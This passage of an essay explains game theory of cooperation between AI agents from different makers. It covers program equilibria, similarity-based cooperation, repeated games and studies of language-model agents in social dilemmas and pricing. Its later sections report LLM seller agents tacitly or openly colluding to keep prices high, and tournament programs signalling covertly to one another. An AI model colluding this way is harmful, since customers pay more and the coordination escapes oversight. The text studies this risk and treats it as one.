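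Current language models also differ in how they respond to similarity between players. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with a score for how similar the other player was, and read the models' reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, and defected even at 100% similarity. Others took the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did, and mostly assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. If a model of this second kind played GPT-5.4 mini after being wrongly told that it was playing its twin, it would cooperate and get the worst possible payoff when GPT-5.4 mini defected.

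### Where a shared procedure stops helping

Even agents that do share a procedure gain little from it on a narrow street. Identical deterministic taxis would always jam, like the identical robots that went for the same charging bay. If each taxi tosses its own coin instead, each company gets only 2 on average.

The taxis can do slightly better because a shared procedure lets them choose the odds jointly. If each taxi goes with probability $p$, each company averages $1+5p-6p^2$ with the payoffs of the Austin example. The best value of $p$ is 5/12, which yields 2.04. Common rationality therefore improves the taxis' result by about 2%, whereas it triples the payoff on the server. A taxi that always gave way to one that always went would get 3, but a procedure that treats the two alike can't make them behave differently in this way.

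Hofstadter discusses a larger version, in which everyone loses if more than one of $N$ players enters. A superrational player rolls an $N$-sided die and enters only if one particular face comes up, which for two players is the same as the coin toss. As $N$ grows, the chance that exactly one player enters falls to about 37%.

Hofstadter also tried a milder version on his readers in 1983. Anyone could enter a lottery by sending *Scientific American* a postcard asking for as many entries as they liked, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people had thought seriously about it. If each of them had rolled a 6,667-sided die and sent a single entry only if it landed on one chosen face, the average prize would have been nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, which alone would have cut the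 prize below $900, and 14 asked for a googolplex, a number too long to write out in full. Any one of those 14 requests was enough to reduce the prize to almost nothing. Hofstadter had explained the reasoning about dice in the column that announced the lottery, and a few readers told him that they had followed it, rolled and stayed out.

Asymmetric games cause a different problem. Suppose A can cap its use of the server at any percentage, while B can only pause its jobs or let them run. A can no longer expect B to "do the same," because B has no equivalent of a 40% cap. The two agents might still share a procedure, so that each would act as the other does if they traded places. But sharing a procedure doesn't by itself determine which pair of moves it should select, and some pairs will favor A while others favor B. A rule such as "maximize the total" or "split the gain equally" would determine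 the pair, but the agents would need to share that rule too.

The most serious difficulty for agents from different developers is that they may share only part of a procedure, or none at all. Kundu and colleagues model partial similarity in symmetric games. They let $b$ be the probability that, if one agent switches strategy, another makes the same switch, and they assume that the other agent otherwise keeps its strategy. A strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if no agent would gain by switching under these assumptions. This is an ordinary equilibrium when $b$ is 0, while at $b = 1$ the agents must play a strategy that is best for all of them if all play it.

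If we apply this to the server and count only outright switches from one move to the other, an agent in a pair where both defect should expect $3b$ from switching to cooperation and 1 from staying, so it should switch if $b$ is above one third. An agent in a pair where both cooperate should expect $5-4b$ from switching to defection and 3 from staying, so it should keep cooperating only if $b$ is at least one half.

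Kundu and colleagues also prove that, as $b$ approaches 1, any similarity equilibrium comes close to the best result the agents could get by all playing the same strategy. The guarantee weakens quickly in groups, however. With $n$ equally similar agents, each agent's shortfall can be as large as

$$1-b^{\,n-1}$$

of the gap between its highest and lowest payoffs. At $b=0.95$ this is 5% for two agents and 62% for twenty.

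All this assumes that A can estimate $b$. In two older lines of work, the agents can observe something about each other before they choose.

### Agents that read each other's code

In a *program game*, each principal submits a computer program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before picking a move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits the concept to Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004, although McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 had already used programs that read each other's code to achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* is an ordinary equilibrium in the choice of programs rather than moves, so neither principal would gain by submitting a different program.

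The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If A's and B's makers both submit it, the agents hold back and get 3 each. If one maker swaps in a greedier program, the code no longer matches, so the other agent runs at full speed and the greedier program gets 1 at best. Neither maker therefore gains by switching, even if the agents don't trust each other or share a theory of rational choice. Each maker's choice of program now affects what the other agent does, so even Lewis would have a reason to submit the cooperative one.

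A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is useless between strangers, because their developers would have to agree beforehand on the program's exact text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the programs defect against each other, even though the comment does not change how the copy runs.

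*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) gets rid of this requirement with programs that look for a mathematical proof about each other. The basic version, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to commit itself. But they do cooperate, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives:

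1. Let $P$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with another FairBot.
2. If a proof of $P$ exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes $P$ true. The proof system can establish this "if" from FairBot's code alone.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, holds that a system able to prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.
4. A proof of $P$ therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

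A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, since a sound proof system can't prove something false. Two FairBots can cooperate without having identical code, so two companies could write theirs separately. Real programs can't search through proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a version with a built-in limit, called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). Two DupocBots also form a cooperative equilibrium.

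A program can also simulate the other program instead of proving things about it. If both programs always simulate each other before choosing, they never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise simulating the other program and copying the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops once one of them cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain copies that move. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A program that always defects against this one would occasionally score 5 but average only 1.2, well below the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. This method fails with three players, because each simulation can start two more and the number grows exponentially.

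Agents from different developers may use different cooperative designs, so it matters a great deal whether those designs cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* reports that the proof-based ones do. But developers don't have to submit a cooperative program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. A developer that expects its rival to submit a program that always defects can do no better than to submit one too.

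Companies also have good reason not to let rivals' agents read their code, just as they have good reason not to lend out their best systems for joint training. If they did allow it, each agent would need to verify that the code it read was the code the other agent was running. It is also hard to prove how an agent built on a language model will behave, because its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers as well as its instructions and tools. Simulating the agent would require a copy of all of these and enough time to run them.

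### Agents that see only how alike they are

Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a much smaller disclosure in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Before choosing, each agent sees a single, possibly noisy number that measures how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. A policy can then cooperate when the difference is small and defect when it is large.

In the worked example, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are the same as on the server. Cooperating therefore always gives the other agent 3, and defecting always gives the defector 1, which makes the arithmetic easier. Each maker picks only a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is at most that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The table gives the results for a few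 pairs of thresholds.

| A's threshold | B's threshold | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With both thresholds at 1, the agents always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. An agent can't be made to defect more without also looking less similar to the other agent, which responds by defecting more itself. For example, if A's maker lowers A's threshold to 0.9, A defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 from doing so, but B then defects 10% of the time, which lowers A's payoff by 0.3.

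The third and fourth rows are less encouraging for strangers. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium if both makers choose it, and so is always defecting. Suppose A's maker chooses 0.5 and B's chooses 1. Each threshold works well enough when an agent meets a copy of itself, but when A and B meet, B gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get if both defected. The makers face the same problem as with the levers, this time in choosing thresholds.

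Unlike two people choosing between identical levers, they have a reason to pick the same option, since a threshold of 1 is better for both than any lower threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result. If the game is symmetric and each action has a fixed effect on each player's payoff, whatever the other player does, then any equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. The measure of difference must also meet some conditions, including that no policy counts as more similar to a player's own than an exact copy does. The theorem doesn't apply to the two taxis, because what a taxi gains by going depends entirely on whether the other one waits.

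Another theorem shows that, outside those conditions, any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit it to is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. For example, under one such measure, there is an equilibrium in which A always cooperates and B cooperates only two thirds of the time. Whoever designs the measure therefore has considerable influence over how much each player gets.

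The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. When two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first practiced cooperating with copies of itself and scoring as high as it could against random opponents. Twenty-six of these runs reached partial cooperation, and the average score across all 28 was −2.77. But the networks became less cooperative as they adapted, and they could adapt to the partner they were scored with, unlike two strangers at a first meeting.

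Strangers would also need a trustworthy source for the number. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator that can inspect both policies, or agents that can see their policies came from the same code base. Companies might accept a mediator more readily than a rival reading their code, though they would have to appoint it before the agents met.

Comparing the agents' answers on public tests would be easier, and Kundu and colleagues tried this with language models. Some models cooperated even when the similarity scores were random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as highly similar to their own. The threshold example also depends on an agent automatically looking less similar when it defects more. Scores from public tests lack this property, because a company could change how its agent acts on a shared server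 without changing its test answers.

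## How agents from different makers behave in social dilemmas and price competition

### When the agents will meet again

Suppose the two agents on the shared server meet every night instead of once. They still can't exchange messages, but each can tell from the server's load what the other did the night before and respond. If B runs at full speed while A holds back, A can run at full speed the next night. Repetition can therefore partly replace an enforceable promise, because what an agent does tonight affects how the other treats it tomorrow.

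Whether this makes cooperation worthwhile depends on how much the agents care about later nights. Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent puts on tomorrow's payoff relative to tonight's. It can also stand for the probability that the two will meet again. Suppose B follows a rule known as *grim trigger*, which holds back until A runs at full speed once and then runs at full speed forever. If A always holds back, it gets 3 every night. If A runs at full speed, it gets 5 tonight and 1 every night afterward. Holding back is at least as good if

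$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least one half. If $\delta$ is the chance of another meeting, A needs to expect at least two meetings on average, counting tonight's.

A gentler rule, *tit-for-tat*, holds back on the first night and then copies whatever the other agent did the night before. Against tit-for-tat, A can also cheat by alternating between full speed and holding back, which gives it payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Holding back every night beats this only if $\delta$ is at least two thirds, so a more forgiving partner needs a longer future to keep A from cheating.

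The condition has to hold for each agent separately. If A's $\delta$ is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, the average is above one half, but B would still take the 5. Cooperation can also break down if both agents know which night is the last. No punishment can follow that night, so both run at full speed. That removes the reason to hold back on the night before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier night, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*.

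Strangers also have the problem that many rules are workable. It is still an equilibrium for both agents to always run at full speed, since neither can gain by holding back if the other never does. Even two cooperative rules can work badly together. Suppose both makers choose tit-for-tat, but B's maker has it run at full speed on the first night as a precaution. Each agent then copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 instead of 3. Two ordinary tit-for-tat agents that occasionally make a wrong move by accident average only 2.25, because in the long run they spend equal time in all four cells of the payoff table.

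### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the first large test of how independently written programs would do in such meetings. He invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the server example. The 14 entries and a program that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every other program, and the highest total score won. A program could learn about its opponent only from the opponent's moves.

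The winner was tit-for-tat, the shortest program, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, and it loses by five points over 200 rounds to a program that always defects. It won because it earned 3 points per round with every program that cooperated, while more aggressive entries lowered each other's scores. None of the top eight entries ever defected first.

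Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, in which no program could know which round would be last. The entrants could read his analysis, and some designed programs to take advantage of forgiving opponents, but tit-for-tat won again. This is good evidence that strangers can cooperate through their moves alone, but a program's success in a tournament depends on who else enters. If most of the other programs had always defected, tit-for-tat would have had few opponents to cooperate with.

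In a 2004 rerun, a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 entries. Each opened with a fixed pattern of five to ten moves so that the team's programs could recognize one another. When two of them did, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. Against other entrants' programs, the Southampton programs defected to keep their opponents' scores down. The team took the top three places, and many of its other entries finished near the bottom.

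The programs communicated through their opening moves. These moves sacrificed few points in a long match, and both programs interpreted them the same way because the same people had written both. The strategy did not raise the team's combined score, since a pair earns 5 points a round this way and 6 by cooperating. It worked because the tournament ranked programs individually. A company with many agents in a market could do something similar if it cared more about the profits of a few of them than about the total.

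### How far models differ in their willingness to cooperate

Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs for the prisoner's dilemma, but language models can play it without such preparation, so researchers can compare the habits that the models' makers have given them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 standard games. For the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso gave each model the rules, the history of play and the number of rounds, which was ten, and replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters.

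The models did about equally well in coordination games, with rates between 0.62 and 0.85. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, however, they cooperated between 1.5% and 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in one-shot experiments. The table shows three models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Cooperation overall | First round | Tenth round | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
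|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | about 100% | 57% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 87% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 3% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.6 behaved much like tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more often than not through the ninth round, then always defected in the tenth and final round, when its partner could no longer punish it. A partner could easily have mistaken one model for the other after nine rounds. In human experiments, cooperation in a known final round is usually between 10% and 20%, so Opus 4.6 kept cooperating much longer than people do. Since it rarely cooperated after a partner defected, the decline in its cooperation from the first round to the last may mostly reflect its partners' defections.

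Only some of these numbers come from encounters between models. Affonso had 16 models, most of them inexpensive, play each other in every combination, with five trials per pairing. The other nine, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, faced only fixed programs such as tit-for-tat and "always defect," with one trial each, so the study includes no games between those two models. The models with the highest and lowest cooperation rates therefore faced different sets of opponents. That probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even with partners that had just cooperated with it.

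The coordination rates are also averages over games that mostly lasted many rounds, so two models that failed to coordinate at first could adjust. This makes the rates a limited guide to how models coordinate with strangers. Models with the same average may still follow opposite conventions at a first meeting, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did with the light in Cat and Dog.

Affonso concludes that a model's maker predicts its willingness to cooperate better than its size or generation does, but the maker's name is less useful for predicting how a rival's agent will behave than this suggests. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Only Anthropic's models had fairly similar rates, and even there the two smallest cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger ones about 70%. Over time, rates fell among OpenAI's small models,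 from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 56.8%. An agent that has learned to expect cooperation from a particular company's model may therefore encounter very different behavior after an update.

### Strategies that models write

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write complete strategies, a method closer to Axelrod's. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles and converted them to Python. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds.

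The scores were used to simulate evolution among 12 agents, each starting with one of the three attitudes. Agents whose attitude earned more were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent, until all 12 had the same attitude. The aggressive attitude took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. If payoffs made no difference, it would take over a third of the time in a population that started with four agents of each kind. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral ones narrowly won the other two.

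Mistakes weakened this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, aggressive strategies took over in 14% to 40% of runs. When eight of the twelve agents also started out aggressive, these strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance, and the highest rate came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real agents also misread each other, so the results with noise are probably the better guide to encounters on a road or a server.

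All the strategies in a population came from the same model, so this study provides no direct evidence of what happens when Claude's strategies meet Gemini's. Each model had instructions to write both aggressive and cooperative strategies, and the simulation measured which did better, not how willing the model was to cooperate. That may be why GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest share of cooperative outcomes here (70% under one prompt), although two other small OpenAI models came last in the study by Affonso.

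### Six models in direct play

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models from different companies play each other. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers ran every combination of players three times in each of four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. They instructed each model to maximize its own points.

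In one-shot games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then added one of several *mechanisms*, changes to the game that give selfish players a reason to cooperate:

- Under repetition, the same players met again after each round with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players got new partners each round and saw what those partners had recently done. A richer version also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
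- Under mediation, a player could hand its decision to a mediator whose plan was public, for example "cooperate if everyone delegates to me, and otherwise defect."
- Under contracts, players could agree to payments that depended on what each of them did.

The researchers proved that under each of these mechanisms, any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game can also be an equilibrium. In the repeated versions, this requires a high enough probability of another round, and for reputation it requires the richer form. In their prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger is an equilibrium if that probability is at least one half, and they used 0.8. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem can't be used to predict what strangers will do.

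The table shows how close the players came to full cooperation, on a scale from 0 (the payoff when everyone defects) to 1 (the payoff when everyone cooperates). The last column shows the score after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Mechanism | Players exchange proposals | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.07 | 0.02 |
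| Repetition | No | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | No | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, richer history | No | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Yes | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Only the first four rows are no-communication cases. Under mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted on the proposals, and the game enforced the winner. Repetition got more than halfway to full cooperation without proposals, votes or enforcement, which is encouraging for agents that expect to meet the same partner again. The 0.99 is less relevant to a first meeting because it describes a population from which users have mostly removed the models that cooperated badly.

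Reputation did much worse than repetition. In theory, a new partner's record should help an agent decide how to treat it, but the record can be hard to interpret. A partner that defected last round may have been exploiting someone or punishing a known defector. The richer history could show which, but scores with it were no higher, and perhaps a little lower. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

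The models were probably not working out anything like the condition on $\delta$. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, changing the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference under repetition, and under reputation, cooperation was higher when the chance was lower. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because the models had seen so much about it in training. In two of the less straightforward games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and the Qwen model often defected in the first round, even under repetition.

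Instructions probably matter a good deal as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost every time in this study's one-shot games but cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. Part of the difference is that players in repeated games have future rounds to consider. But its successor, Sonnet 4.6, still cooperated 59% of the time in the last of ten rounds, when no future rounds remained. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to care only about their own points, while the sample prompt that Affonso prints gives the rules and the history and asks for a choice. Companies will mostly give their agents goals, so the near-constant defection may be closer to how agents will treat strangers in practice.

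### The same mechanism between sellers

In all these games, cooperation benefits everyone in the payoff table, but in a market it may harm people outside the table. In tacit collusion, for example, sellers exchange no messages, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same.

The usual model of price competition is the *Bertrand game*, in which sellers set prices at the same time and customers then choose. Suppose two sellers each buy a product for \$10, and 100 customers a day will pay up to \$20 for it. Everyone buys from the cheaper seller, and if the prices are equal the sellers split the customers. If both charge \$20, each earns \$500 a day. A seller that drops its price to \$19.99 takes all the customers and earns \$999. Its rival can then undercut that price, and the two can keep undercutting each other until both charge close to \$10 and earn almost nothing.

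If the sellers meet every day, a high price can survive for the same reason that holding back can survive on the server. Suppose that after any undercutting, both sellers charge \$10 forever. Each seller then compares \$500 a day with a single gain of nearly \$1,000, and keeping the high price is worthwhile if $\delta$ is at least about one half. With $n$ sellers, each gets only $1/n$ of the profit by cooperating but can still grab nearly all of it for a day, so the condition becomes

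$$\delta\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

This is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight, so tacit collusion should get harder as the number of sellers grows. Customers together pay \$1,000 a day more than they would under full competition.

Researchers found this behavior in simpler programs before language models could set prices. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of each one's long-term reward. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that these programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating, and that they learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Other economists have argued that some results of this kind come from too little exploration rather than from anything like coordination.

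Evidence also comes from a real market, in a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that had only one local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that the programs were responding to each other, although the researchers could not inspect the stations' software.

Language models can set prices without the long and costly training in the market that limits the practical use of Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of models instructed to maximize long-run profit. Each model received both sellers' past prices but could not send messages and was not told that its rival was a program. The pairs quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions they earned nearly as much as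 a monopolist would. Another version, which mentioned that a lower price could bring more sales, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

When one seller cut its price, the other tended to respond with low prices for several periods, much as the theory predicts. To test whether reasoning about price wars contributed to high prices, Fish and colleagues rewound sessions and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report similar results when the two sellers use different pricing agents, and with the newer GPT-5.2.

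Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters then removed all direct channels and left only a public board of listings, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny.

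According to the theory, eight sellers should find this difficult, so the result is a warning that a public price list can be enough. But matching prices don't prove that prices were high, since sellers of identical goods would also match if they had competed down to cost. Anthropic calls the behavior collusion but does not give the prices or name the models in this game. The other experiments in the report used Claude models, so the sellers were probably very similar. Sellers running on different companies' models might not have matched so exactly.

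### Markets that mix makers

Lee tested that possibility with inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Each model saw all the prices from the last 20 periods and could leave itself two short notes. Every product cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, above cost because the products differed slightly and not all customers bought the cheapest. The price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 2.05.

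The table shows average profit over the last 50 periods, on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. Each market had two sellers using the model in the row and two using the model in the column, so all four sellers in each diagonal cell used the same model. Each pairing had 20 runs.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
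| **Claude** | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | | | | −0.15 |

Mixing makers did not reliably restore competition. Gemini and Claude together earned more than either did alone, and adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market tripled the score. In the all-GPT markets, prices mostly drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, so GPT's negative scores are not a sign of healthy competition. Mixing had a clear effect only in markets with one seller from each company, where the score averaged 0.02. Half of those runs ended near the competitive price, and customers kept 94% of what they would gain from competition over monopoly. The effects for particular pairs are suggestive, but with 20 runs each they could be due to chance.

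Habits that look like conventions partly explain this. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped changing, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. In four of the all-Gemini markets, prices never fell. The sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

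This collusion is unusual by the standards of the theory, because punishment did little to sustain it. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this. In their markets with Gemini, they charged about six cents less and earned more, by over a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. High prices that depend on nobody trying to undercut them seem fragile, and a company could probably build an agent that finds and exploits them. But customers might not gain much if that agent priced only a few cents below its rivals, as DeepSeek did.

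Two other studies suggest that the maker of the model is only one of the differences that matter. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead each was told to plan. Two patient sellers reached prices 22% above the competitive level. Prices were only 10% above it when a patient seller faced a shortsighted one, as expected if collusion requires each seller to value the future enough. They were 7% above it when one seller could see less of its competitor's price history than the other. But pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the large one led and the small one followed.

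Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. This decline fits the theory, but Anthropic reported matching among as many as eight sellers, so it is hard to name a safe number of competitors.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied how sellers used a model. Sellers that read the full price history and posted a new price every period could keep prices high, even when their products were identical. Other sellers saw only a summary of their own profits and periodically chose the probability of charging each price. When sellers of this second kind competed with each other, they moved toward competitive prices. Two shops using the same company's model could therefore behave as if their models came from different makers. In some mixed markets, one seller set a high price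 and the other learned to charge just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Limiting use of a shared server and keeping a price high are cooperative moves in the same kind of game, and the rule "cooperate with those who cooperate" succeeds in both settings. The sellers' payoffs do not include what customers lose by paying higher prices. A developer that makes its agent more willing to cooperate with strangers may therefore get an agent that shares a server better but also keeps prices high at customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their work and recommend caution in using it.

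There is a little evidence that models that cooperate more in social dilemmas also sustain higher profits in price competition. Affonso and Lee both tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Haiku cooperated about 39% of the time in Affonso's study and had the highest profits of any single-model market in Lee's. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated and did not sustain high profits, although its drifting prices were no better for customers. Two models are far too few to establish a pattern. Still, the Claude and Gemini sellers' notes to themselves mentioned cooperating or coordinating in about half of all periods, and colluding in more than a fifth.

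Telling agents to cooperate in general but not to collude may not prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a written ban in the prompt and found no reliable improvement. The study used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Two firms chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by each taking over the market for one of them. Mixed pairs colluded in this way about as much as matched pairs.

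A program that monitored the market for signs of collusion did help. It imposed fines, which rose to 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could suspend repeat offenders. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The agents did not have to understand why collusion was wrong, because the fines made it less profitable. But the program could impose the fines only because it had access to both firms' production data and had power over both firms, regardless of who had made their models.

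## Bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness

Two agents on a shared server may not trust each other to hold back, but both know that holding back is the cooperative move. Other encounters offer several ways to cooperate, and each agent may prefer a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the principals rank differently.

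In a bargaining problem, such as the Austin street, any of several agreements would hold without enforcement once both agents expected it, but the agents prefer different ones. Choosing among identical levers isn't a bargaining problem, because neither agent minds which lever they pull as long as both pull the same one. The prisoner's dilemma isn't one either, because each agent gains by breaking the one obvious agreement.

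### Symmetric and asymmetric cases

An obvious fair way to settle who goes first on the street is a coin toss that both taxis can see. Stastny and colleagues call a rule *impartial* if it gives the same result when the parties trade places, and neither company could use an impartial rule to object to the coin. The companies would therefore have little to argue about, though their taxis may still block each other because they have no coin to look at.

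In an asymmetric game, the developers can disagree about what is fair. Suppose two companies' agents each save half of a shared dataset in either a new format or an old one, and the data are useless unless the formats match. The example is invented, but the payoffs come from a game that Stastny and colleagues use. Agent A's payoff comes first.

| | B uses the new format | B uses the old format |
|---|---|---|
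| **A uses the new format** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses the old format** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria. A maker could choose between them using a *welfare function*, a rule that scores each outcome by combining everyone's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues discuss four such functions.

| Welfare function | What it favors | Result here | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
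| Utilitarian | The largest total | New format | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The best result for whoever does worst | Old format | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | Shared coin toss | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal shares of the most each could hope to gain | Shared coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

Gains here are measured from what each agent gets if they fail to agree, which is 0. If the agents use the new format with probability $x$ and the old one otherwise, the Nash product is

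$$(2+2x)(2-x)$$

This product is highest at $x=\tfrac12$, where it is 4.5. Either format alone gives a product of 4, so without a coin toss the Nash rule doesn't favor either one. Both agents also have to see the same toss. The last digit on a clock might serve as the coin, but only if the developers have already agreed on what it means, for example that an even digit means the new format.

If A's maker is a utilitarian and B's is an egalitarian, A saves in the new format, B saves in the old one, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. The agents fail to coordinate even though each maker followed a principle it could defend in public and each agent did what its maker intended.

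Choosing at random doesn't help much. The game has an equilibrium in which A picks the new format two times in three and B picks it one time in three. The formats then match 4/9 of the time, and A averages 4/3 while B averages 2/3. If A gave in completely it would get 2, and if B did it would get 1, so either would do better than by choosing at random. But neither can safely give in without knowing that the other won't.

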